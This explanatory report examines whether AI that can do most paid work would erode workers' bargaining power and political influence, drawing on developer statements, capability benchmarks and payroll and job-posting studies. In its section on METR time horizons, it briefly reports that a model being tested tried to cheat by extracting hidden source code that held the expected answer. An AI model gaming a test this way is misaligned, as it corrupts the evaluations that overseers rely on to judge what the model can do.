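# AI automation and human bargaining power: how to judge whether people are losing their economic and political influence step by step

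## What the claim says and how to test it

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economically valuable work is roughly work that someone will pay for. Most adults live on that pay, and much of their power to make demands of employers and governments comes from the fact that somebody needs their work.

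One argument in AI governance is that if machines come to outperform people at most paid work, people could lose first their livelihoods, then their bargaining power (the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something if you refused), and finally their political influence. This end state is called disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to shape the economic, social and political outcomes that affect them. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why nobody would stop it. The losses reach one group at a time, and the groups still unharmed leave the others to fight alone.

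### What developers say they want

Park and Tegmark interpret OpenAI's mission as building such systems, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) interprets the new charter the same way. The charter's wording is a little looser, since OpenAI committed to trying to build AGI but said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build it.

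OpenAI's leaders now describe the goal differently. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) without repeating the definition. He used the term AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the charter, and warned of a future in which a handful of companies hold power through superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. In June he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They saw deciding what is worth doing as a key long-term role for people. Yet the first of the three goals in the same plan is an automated AI researcher. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, the company had aimed the previous autumn for a fully autonomous one by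 March 2028. It is still heading in that direction but has scaled back the target, and now expects AI to do a significant fraction of its research by that date, in tandem with staff.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to set limits on it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Such a limit might not protect anyone's job, because a model could do most paid work and still be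 easy to monitor.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI still thinks AGI lies in the future. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The 2018 definition is more useful here because a spiritual concept is hard to test, whereas anyone can compare how well people and AI do a sample of paid work.

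Other developers disagree publicly about the goal. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* says the company aims to give each person an assistant for their own goals, whereas unnamed rivals would automate "all valuable work" and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". The magazine *Entrepreneur* gave the start-up Mechanize as an example of what Meta had in mind.

None of these statements is strong evidence about what will happen to work, because a tool that empowers its user can also replace someone the user used to pay. For example, when a shop owner uses ChatGPT to translate a brochure she would otherwise have paid a translator to do, she gains the agency that OpenAI promises and the translator loses a commission.

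### The argument in five links

The path from capable machines to powerless people has five links, each of which can fail.

1. AI can do most paid work. This fails if a large part of that work stays out of reach, perhaps because it needs hands, physical presence or a person to hold responsible.
2. Employers use AI in place of people. They might instead give it to the staff they have and sell more.
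3. Workers' bargaining power falls. It could rise, if AI makes the work that remains for people more valuable and few can do it.
4. This happens in stages that keep the people affected from uniting. A blow broad enough to alarm everyone would break this link, and so would plain solidarity between occupations.
5. Lost economic leverage becomes lost political influence, as proponents of the "gradual disempowerment" thesis hold. Votes, courts and organisations may turn out to work without it.

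A claim that depends on five steps is less likely to be true than it seems. If a reader gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole claim has about a 33% chance. At 90% per step, it has about a 59% chance. But many people can end up worse off even if only some of the steps happen. Falling pay across most occupations, for example, would be serious even if democratic politics carried on as before.

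The steps need not happen in a strict order. People can lose bargaining power while everyone keeps their job, because a credible threat of replacement is enough. The claim that displacement happens in stages is meant to explain why people would fail to prevent their disempowerment. Even without stages, they could be just as disempowered if displacement hit everyone in the same year and they fought it together but lost.

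Much of the expert disagreement concerns the second link. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs distinguishes the "alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade, from the "patient", who expect gradual change over several decades or longer, and the "excited", who expect AI to create more opportunities for human labour than it eliminates. The gradual change that the patient group expects would give people time to retrain, but it would also happen in more stages, and at each stage most people could regard the problem as someone else's.

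### The economics, with one translator

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A freelance translator, for example, drafts, checks terminology, revises, asks clients what the text is for and takes responsibility for mistakes. AI is a substitute for her when it does one of these tasks instead of her, such as writing the first draft. It is a complement when it makes her own work more valuable. If she can revise three machine drafts in the time one translation used to take, and clients still want a person to take responsibility for the result, an hour of her work is worth more.

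Whether substitution reduces the number of translation jobs depends on how much work remains after the draft, and on how much more translation clients buy once it is cheap. We therefore can't infer job losses from the number of tasks AI affects. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman on a world in which AI affects 30% to 40% of the tasks in the economy. That world could have many fewer jobs, or the same number of rather different ones. Nor can we infer job losses from exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does.

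Displacement means that work passes from people to machines. It can happen without layoffs, as when the agency sends fewer commissions or does not replace a colleague who retires. Economists weigh displacement against the creation of new tasks. Our translator might now adapt an advertising campaign for twelve small markets, which no client could previously afford. OpenAI describes something similar among its own researchers, who in mid-August 2026 used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work by themselves) for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and teams took on problems that had once required specialist support. However, an AI company's research staff are about the most favourable case for finding new tasks.

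What the translator earns depends on what she produces and on each side's fallback, which is what each gets if they reach no agreement. Suppose a text brings the agency €900. Without her, the agency could find a replacement at short notice and still clear €300, and she could earn €200 elsewhere in the same two days. Working together creates €400 more than the two fallbacks combined. If they split that gain equally, a standard simplification, her fee is €200 plus half of €400, or €400. The table changes one or two of these invented numbers at a time.

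| Situation | Value of the work | Agency's fallback | Translator's fallback | Her fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | €900 | €300 | €200 | €400 |
| The agency can get by with AI and a quick check | €900 | €600 | €200 | €250 |
| Her other clients have AI as well | €900 | €600 | €100 | €200 |
| AI lets her do more, and the agency still needs her | €1,400 | €300 | €200 | €650 |

In the second and third rows, she still does the same work for the same agency, but for half the fee or a little more. The drop in her fee would not appear in employment statistics.

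The labour share applies the same idea to a whole country. It is the part of national income paid to people for work rather than to owners of capital. If the translator is the only person working on the text, her share of its value falls from 44% to 22% between the first row and the third. In the last row it is 46%, so she has kept pace with a larger total. The double-digit GDP growth that OpenAI hopes for in *AI for self empowerment* (2026) could go with either a rising or a falling labour share. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* predicts a falling share, with most of the new wealth going to those who "own the robots".

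### Why earlier automation did not end this way

Machines have taken over most of what people did for a living two centuries ago. Some of the workers they displaced never recovered, such as Britain's handloom weavers, whose pay fell for decades. OpenAI's *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025) concedes that earlier technologies improved work for some and did nothing for many others. But in the countries that industrialised first, working people as a whole mostly gained leverage, along with higher wages, legal unions and the vote.

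Part of the explanation is that the machines left so much for people to do. As Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) writes in *AI and the Economy*, they mainly substituted for physical effort and complemented human thinking. A person who lost work in the fields could therefore move to work that needed judgment or conversation. New kinds of work also kept appearing, and employers had to hire people to do them. Mechanisation often increased workers' bargaining power too, because a refusal to work disrupted more production. One worker minding several power looms can idle far more equipment by walking out than a weaver at a single handloom could.

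AI differs in that it substitutes for cognitive work, but that alone would not reverse the pattern. AI would also have to take over the new tasks about as fast as they appear, and in so many sectors that displaced people could not find work elsewhere. The philosopher Aaron James, whom Park and Tegmark quote, predicts that the machines will "race ahead and do the new tasks as well".

AI would also have to be cheap, which the charter's word "outperform" leaves out. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because her own hours are worth more in the operating theatre. Similarly, AI that beat people at everything would still leave work for them as long as computing power was scarce and had better uses. Economists call this comparative advantage. It guarantees people something useful to do but not a decent wage, since no employer who cares only about the result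 will pay a person more than the AI would cost. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Altman gave the ultimate goal of OpenAI's data-centre building as making AI "too cheap to meter". If he succeeds, pay for any task that AI does equally well will be capped near zero, except where customers want a human for their own sake.

Working horses met all these conditions once tractors and lorries arrived. But horses had no savings or votes, which makes the comparison with people doubtful.

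### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the claim that AI can do most paid work is AI completing whole assignments that clients paid for, to a standard they accept, with the cost of checking included. Success on exam-like tests is weaker evidence, and an executive's belief that AGI has arrived is almost no evidence. The claim would be less plausible if AI kept improving on isolated tasks while people still had to finish most of the assignments.

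Replacement should show up as fewer hires, jobs or commissions in occupations where AI does the most work, compared with similar occupations where it does little, while output holds steady. The comparison is needed because high interest rates or a recession also reduce hiring. Companies that blame AI for layoffs may have other reasons they would rather not mention, but layoff counts also miss graduates who were never hired and freelancers who stopped getting work. Years of steady employment in the occupations that use AI most would be good evidence against replacement.

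Bargaining power is harder to observe. Lower pay for the same work, worse conditions, or strikes that employers can easily withstand would support the third link, especially where employment has not yet changed. A fall in labour's share of income would also be consistent with it, but could have other causes, such as weaker competition between firms. If pay rose along with output among people who use AI, that would count against the link.

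The fourth link consists of two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that displacement reaches groups of workers in sequence, which dated employment figures by occupation and age can show. The second is that people who have not been displaced withhold support from those who have because they do not expect to be next. Their inaction alone is weak evidence for this, since they may like cheap translations or judge that the gains outweigh the harm. A better test is whether people become more willing to help once they learn their own work is at risk. Unions or voters who backed displaced workers in other trades, against their own interests, would be evidence against the second claim.

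It will take longest to find out whether people lose political influence as they lose economic leverage. The clearest evidence would be governments responding less to people's wishes as they depend less on people's work and taxes. Pensioners seem to count against the argument, because politicians court them even though they have no labour to withhold. But pensioners live in societies whose governments still need most other adults to work, so their influence is only a partial guide to what would happen if that need disappeared.

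## How much paid work AI can do

Researchers use two methods to estimate how much paid work AI can do. Some give AI real paid work and compare the results with a professional's, but these tests cover only a small part of the economy. Others list the tasks in each occupation and rate how many of them AI could speed up. These ratings cover almost every occupation but depend on someone's judgment of what AI could do.

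### Tests on real work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with professionals on individual office tasks. The OpenAI team chose 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages from nine major sectors of the US economy. Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, often reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes an expert seven hours. On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the human and AI versions without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons.

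GPT-5.5 later scored 84.9% on GDPval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. That seems to be the latest score against people, and several newer models have come out since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports other tests of professional work in its launch tables, but not GDPval. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reruns the same tasks but compares newer models only with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, against 1600 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the ratings follow the usual chess formula, Claude would win about 82% of its comparisons with DeepSeek's model, but the ratings don't measure how it would do against a human professional.

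GDPval makes the work easier than it would be in an office. Each request contains all the context, so the model does not have to find out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. They found that models did worse when a request gave less context.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, together with their briefs and input files. The work includes architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI passes a project if at least two of three evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed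 2.5% of the projects. These made up only 1.2% of the total price because they were cheaper than average.

Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the figure as 16.1%. Some of the improvement may come from a better set-up, because the agents now have a full desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticises each draft. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

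The index excludes physical work, teamwork and any project that involves talking to the client. It also excludes back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. That exclusion probably lowers AI's score, since programming is one of the things AI does best.

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval's tasks but completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects. One reason is that many of the freelance projects are visual and require skill with specialist software. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was untextured and malformed. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate on the freelance projects at 17.9%, almost three times the rate human graders found, so AI graders' scores call for caution. Brand and Burnham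 (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on both tests would not show that AI can do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. Models generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that time horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

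*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would be able to finish tasks of a work month around the middle of 2027. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had projected that this would happen within five years.

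"A work week" refers to how long a person would take to do the task. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against confusing this with how long an agent can work unattended. The measure also allows the model to fail half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17.4 hours for 50% success, but only 3.1 hours for 80%. The 50% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, partly because long tasks are scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, even after an expansion in January.

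Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The time horizon also leaves out most kinds of work. It mainly measures software tasks with checkable answers, and models do less well where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. An AI that can do a week's programming also may not be able to do a week's work in another trade. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models still fail at transcribing music, which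 a skilled person can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newest, on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees. Epoch is a single employer with unusual work, so this result alone is weak evidence, but it fits the rest of the evidence. AI can already do much self-contained computer work to a professional standard, yet it fails most complete freelance projects, and nobody has shown that it can do most paid work. The scores are rising fast enough that this could change within a few years.

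### Ratings of whole occupations

The best-known ratings come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Human raters and GPT-4 went through the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. They rated a task as directly exposed if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. They rated it as indirectly exposed if that would take additional software built on the model. One of their measures, β, counts each indirectly exposed task as half:

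β = (directly exposed tasks + 0.5 × indirectly exposed tasks) / all tasks

Suppose a translator's job has 20 tasks, and AI speeds up 6 of them directly and 8 more only with added software. Then β = (6 + 0.5 × 8)/20 = 0.5.

An occupation in which all 20 tasks depend on software that nobody has built yet would also have a β of 0.5. The weight of one half is a convention, and changing it can change the results greatly. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks exposed to a language model with a simple interface. When they also gave full weight to tasks exposed through likely additional software, the share rose to about 46%.

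β shows where AI might be useful, whereas the Anthropic Economic Index shows where people use it, at least among the customers of one company. Anthropic matches anonymised conversations with its model Claude to occupational tasks, and sorts them by how the user works with it. A conversation counts as automating if the user hands the task over, either by giving an instruction and taking the result or by passing back error messages until the result works. It counts as augmenting if the user refines a draft together with Claude, asks for an explanation or has Claude check their own work. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) added measures such as the complexity of the task, how much autonomy the user gives Claude and whether it succeeds. Claude produces these measures by answering questions about the transcripts, so they may reflect its misjudgments of its own work.

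The labels "automating" and "augmenting" describe conversations, so they can mislead anyone who wants to know about jobs. A translator who has Claude write a first draft counts as automating, but she keeps the commission and may take on more. If a shop owner works back and forth with Claude on her brochure instead of hiring the translator, that counts as augmenting, even though the translator loses the work.

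In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the government database, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. They found that AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. If that holds beyond text, and some occupations still lose work years before others, costs, regulation or employers' choices will probably explain the gap more than sudden advances in what AI can do.

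### More output, but how many fewer people?

Programming is a good place to see what happens after AI becomes capable, because the tools are strong and developers have used them heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is impressive, though developers under orders to double a count might also split their work into smaller pieces.

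Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not keep up (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). At the upper figure, developers did more than twice as much coding per release as before. The releases may have been bigger. But if reviewing, testing and deciding what to build limited the number of releases, a firm that cut its developers in proportion to the code AI writes would soon have too few people for those tasks.

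About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. Steady employment across the whole economy is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot replace people, because most businesses have not yet adopted it. Payroll studies that compare occupations by AI exposure ratings are more informative.

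### Mistakes in reading the numbers

**Using old scores.** An October 2025 article that put AI at 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index was right when it came out, but the latest score is six times higher. Anyone who quotes a score should give the model and date, and check whether the testers changed the set-up between the scores being compared.

**Reading exposure as job loss.** A β of 0.5 does not mean that half the jobs will disappear. If the translator's 20 tasks take equal time and AI halves the time for all 14 exposed ones, she saves 35% of her hours. Until someone builds the extra software that some of these tasks need, she saves 15%.

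**Ignoring physical work.** GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizon all test work on a computer, so a perfect score on all three would not show whether AI can do nursing or plumbing. Suppose 40% of all pay goes to work that someone has to do in person. An AI that worked only on computers would then have to do five-sixths of the remaining work to reach half of all paid work.

**Success rates leave out the time spent checking.** If a person must check every result and redo the failures from scratch, the average human time per job is the checking time plus the failure rate multiplied by the time the job takes without AI. If checking takes an hour, a seven-hour task would take a person about two hours at GPT-5.5's GDPval score. At Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index, an 11.5-hour project would still take 10.7 hours, and if checking took two hours, using AI would take more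 time than it saved. A client could save more time by giving AI only the projects it is likely to complete. Running the AI also costs money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, not far below the $200 that the median freelancer charged.

**Forgetting liability.** Someone has to pay when a mistake goes undetected. If using AI adds a 1% chance of such a mistake, and the mistake costs $50,000, it adds $500 to the expected cost of each job. An employer might reasonably keep paying a person to do the work even if AI does it better on average.

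## Whether AI is displacing white-collar workers

US employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties into the occupations where AI can do the most, while experienced workers in those occupations have mostly kept their jobs. Several data sets show some version of this pattern, but economists disagree about its size and how much of it AI has caused.

The main evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). The paper uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms employ more than 26 million US workers. The economists published a first version in August 2025 and a revised one a year later, with data up to June 2026.

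### The Canaries study

The economists followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021, which gave them data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by β, the exposure rating from Eloundou and colleagues, and compared how employment in each group and age band had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

They report six facts. First, they see no widespread job losses from AI. Employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations.

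The second fact is that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, and there would have been 110 if those occupations had kept pace with the rest. Their employment is therefore about 19% lower than it would have been. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Even if AI explained the whole gap, it would not have taken 19% of young people's jobs, because about half of the gap is growth that did not happen.

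The gap has also widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Earlier versions of the study led with figures of 13% and then 16%, but those came from regressions that compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm, so that a firm's general troubles would not look like an effect of AI. The 19% figure is not adjusted this way, so 13%, 16% and 19% do not form a trend.

The within-firm comparison is in principle the better evidence, but its estimates became more sensitive to technical choices after the economists improved their data processing. They concede in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the revision, that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

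Fourth, the gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer new people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

The fifth fact links the decline to how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index's estimates of how often users delegate tasks to Claude and how often they work on them with it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where delegation was one standard deviation higher. The association weakened with age. Where people mostly worked with Claude, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, although the Index's labels describe conversations, not jobs.

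Sixth, base pay has hardly diverged between occupations more and less exposed to AI, so employers have adjusted the number of jobs rather than salaries. The data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed occupations.

### Interest rates and other suspects

Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, think most of this has little to do with AI. *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) examines 238 million US job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate rises in four decades that March. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed. The two economists consider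 these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

They also doubt that firms could have adopted AI so fast. Almost half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI sold a version of ChatGPT for companies.

Iscenko and Curto Millet explain partly by arithmetic why the young suffered most. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody for a year but lay nobody off. As everyone ages a year, the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter because no new 22-year-olds arrive, while each older group gains as many people as it loses. A general hiring freeze therefore looks like one aimed at the young. Consistent with this, they found that postings for junior and senior roles had fallen roughly in parallel.

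This explains 2022 and 2023 well, but not why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the Canaries data every month, notes that with the broadest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. If so, the Google economists could be right about the start of the slump even if the Stanford economists are right about what followed.

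*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government records to compare industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker estimates that interest-rate policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce it is measured against had shrunk. Hiring fell as soon as ChatGPT appeared. That timing is consistent with AI as the cause, but it also raises the Google economists' objection that few firms could have put the technology to use that quickly.

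Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by adjusting for them. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell behind growth in the least exposed group. These figures differ from the 19% because they compare only the top and bottom groups.

| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
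|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates changes little. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

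Remote work could hurt young people if firms are reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. But AI-exposed occupations also did worse among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explained much more of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link with AI exposure, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the data.

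The technology industry's cutbacks after its pandemic hiring surge explain even less of the estimate, which is essentially unchanged after excluding computer occupations and only slightly smaller after excluding technology firms.

Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap by half or more, and of the four adjusted figures in the last two rows, only the 9.1 is even marginally distinguishable from zero. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates. But young workers also fell behind in exposed occupations where few people have degrees,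 so education can't be the whole explanation.

The exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Among young workers, they gained about 13 points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020 and had lost that lead by November 2022. They then fell about 17 points further, although the decline should have stopped once the lead was gone if it were only a pandemic boom unwinding.

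The strongest reason for caution is that the American Community Survey, a national survey, shows a much smaller gap between 2022 and 2024: 2.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference. Most of it comes from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed occupations doing much better than those in unexposed ones. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. The evidence for a decline in white-collar business jobs is therefore fairly good, but it doesn't support applying the 19% figure to young Americans in general.

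### Do the firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

If AI is responsible, the decline should be largest in the firms that use it. Two studies compared these firms with others and reached opposite results.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at 281,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms (3.7%) had done so, but these firms were large and accounted for about 16% of employment. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms. It then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms over six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in its trend. The relative decline in junior employment came mainly from slower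 hiring, as in the ADP data.

They also found that, after 2023, tasks that AI can do became less likely to appear in adopters' advertisements for junior roles, but not in those for senior roles. This helps distinguish the effect of AI from that of a rise in interest rates, which might reduce the number of junior jobs but would not obviously change their content in this way.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied 11 occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, including accountants, software developers and journalists. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of hours and earnings. They could rule out average effects larger than 2% on hours or earnings two years after ChatGPT's release, and they found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations. Most people who used chatbots said they spent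 the time saved on other tasks.

Early-career employment also fell in several of these occupations in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others. The share of early-career workers across the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that workplaces encouraging chatbot use could account for at most 0.14 points of that decline.

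The two studies may have reached different results because they define adoption differently. About 43% of the Danish workplaces encouraged chatbot use, which could mean just an email from management. An American firm that recruits a specialist to build AI into its operations has probably gone much further, and may already want fewer junior staff. That possibility weakens the American result, because plans to shrink could have led firms to adopt AI, rather than the other way round.

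Both studies could also miss employers that stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. The Danish study would count such a firm as a non-adopter if it had not yet encouraged anyone to use a chatbot. Hosseini and Lichtinger think expectations may explain why junior employment began to fall in early 2023, much sooner than automation normally has an effect. They add that the decline could be temporary if firms overestimated what AI would do. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do much of what they can do now, so we can learn little from them about the past two years.

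### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts for November 2026, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of them (28%) to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

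Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically laid off more than 1.5 million people a month for all reasons in the mid-2020s. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, but few laid-off white-collar workers will move into those jobs.

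These counts record what employers say they plan to do and why. Some of the cuts are years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to reduce its supply-chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030 through automation, according to 中财网. Employers' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones.

The totals give some grounds for that suspicion. Announced job cuts of all kinds were 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Cuts blamed on AI rose over the same period, so their share of the total went from about 5% to 21%. Firms may have replaced more people with AI while cuts for other reasons fell, or they may have given a more fashionable reason for cuts they would have made anyway. The monthly figures vary too much to reflect changes in the technology, since cuts blamed on AI were more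 than 16 times higher in November than in October.

A better test of whether AI caused a layoff is whether the company can say which work AI has taken over. Challenger and Lightcast, a company that analyses job postings, both argue that a layoff plan should identify that work, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The claim that AI caused the cut would be more convincing still if the company did not quietly rehire afterwards or move the work abroad.

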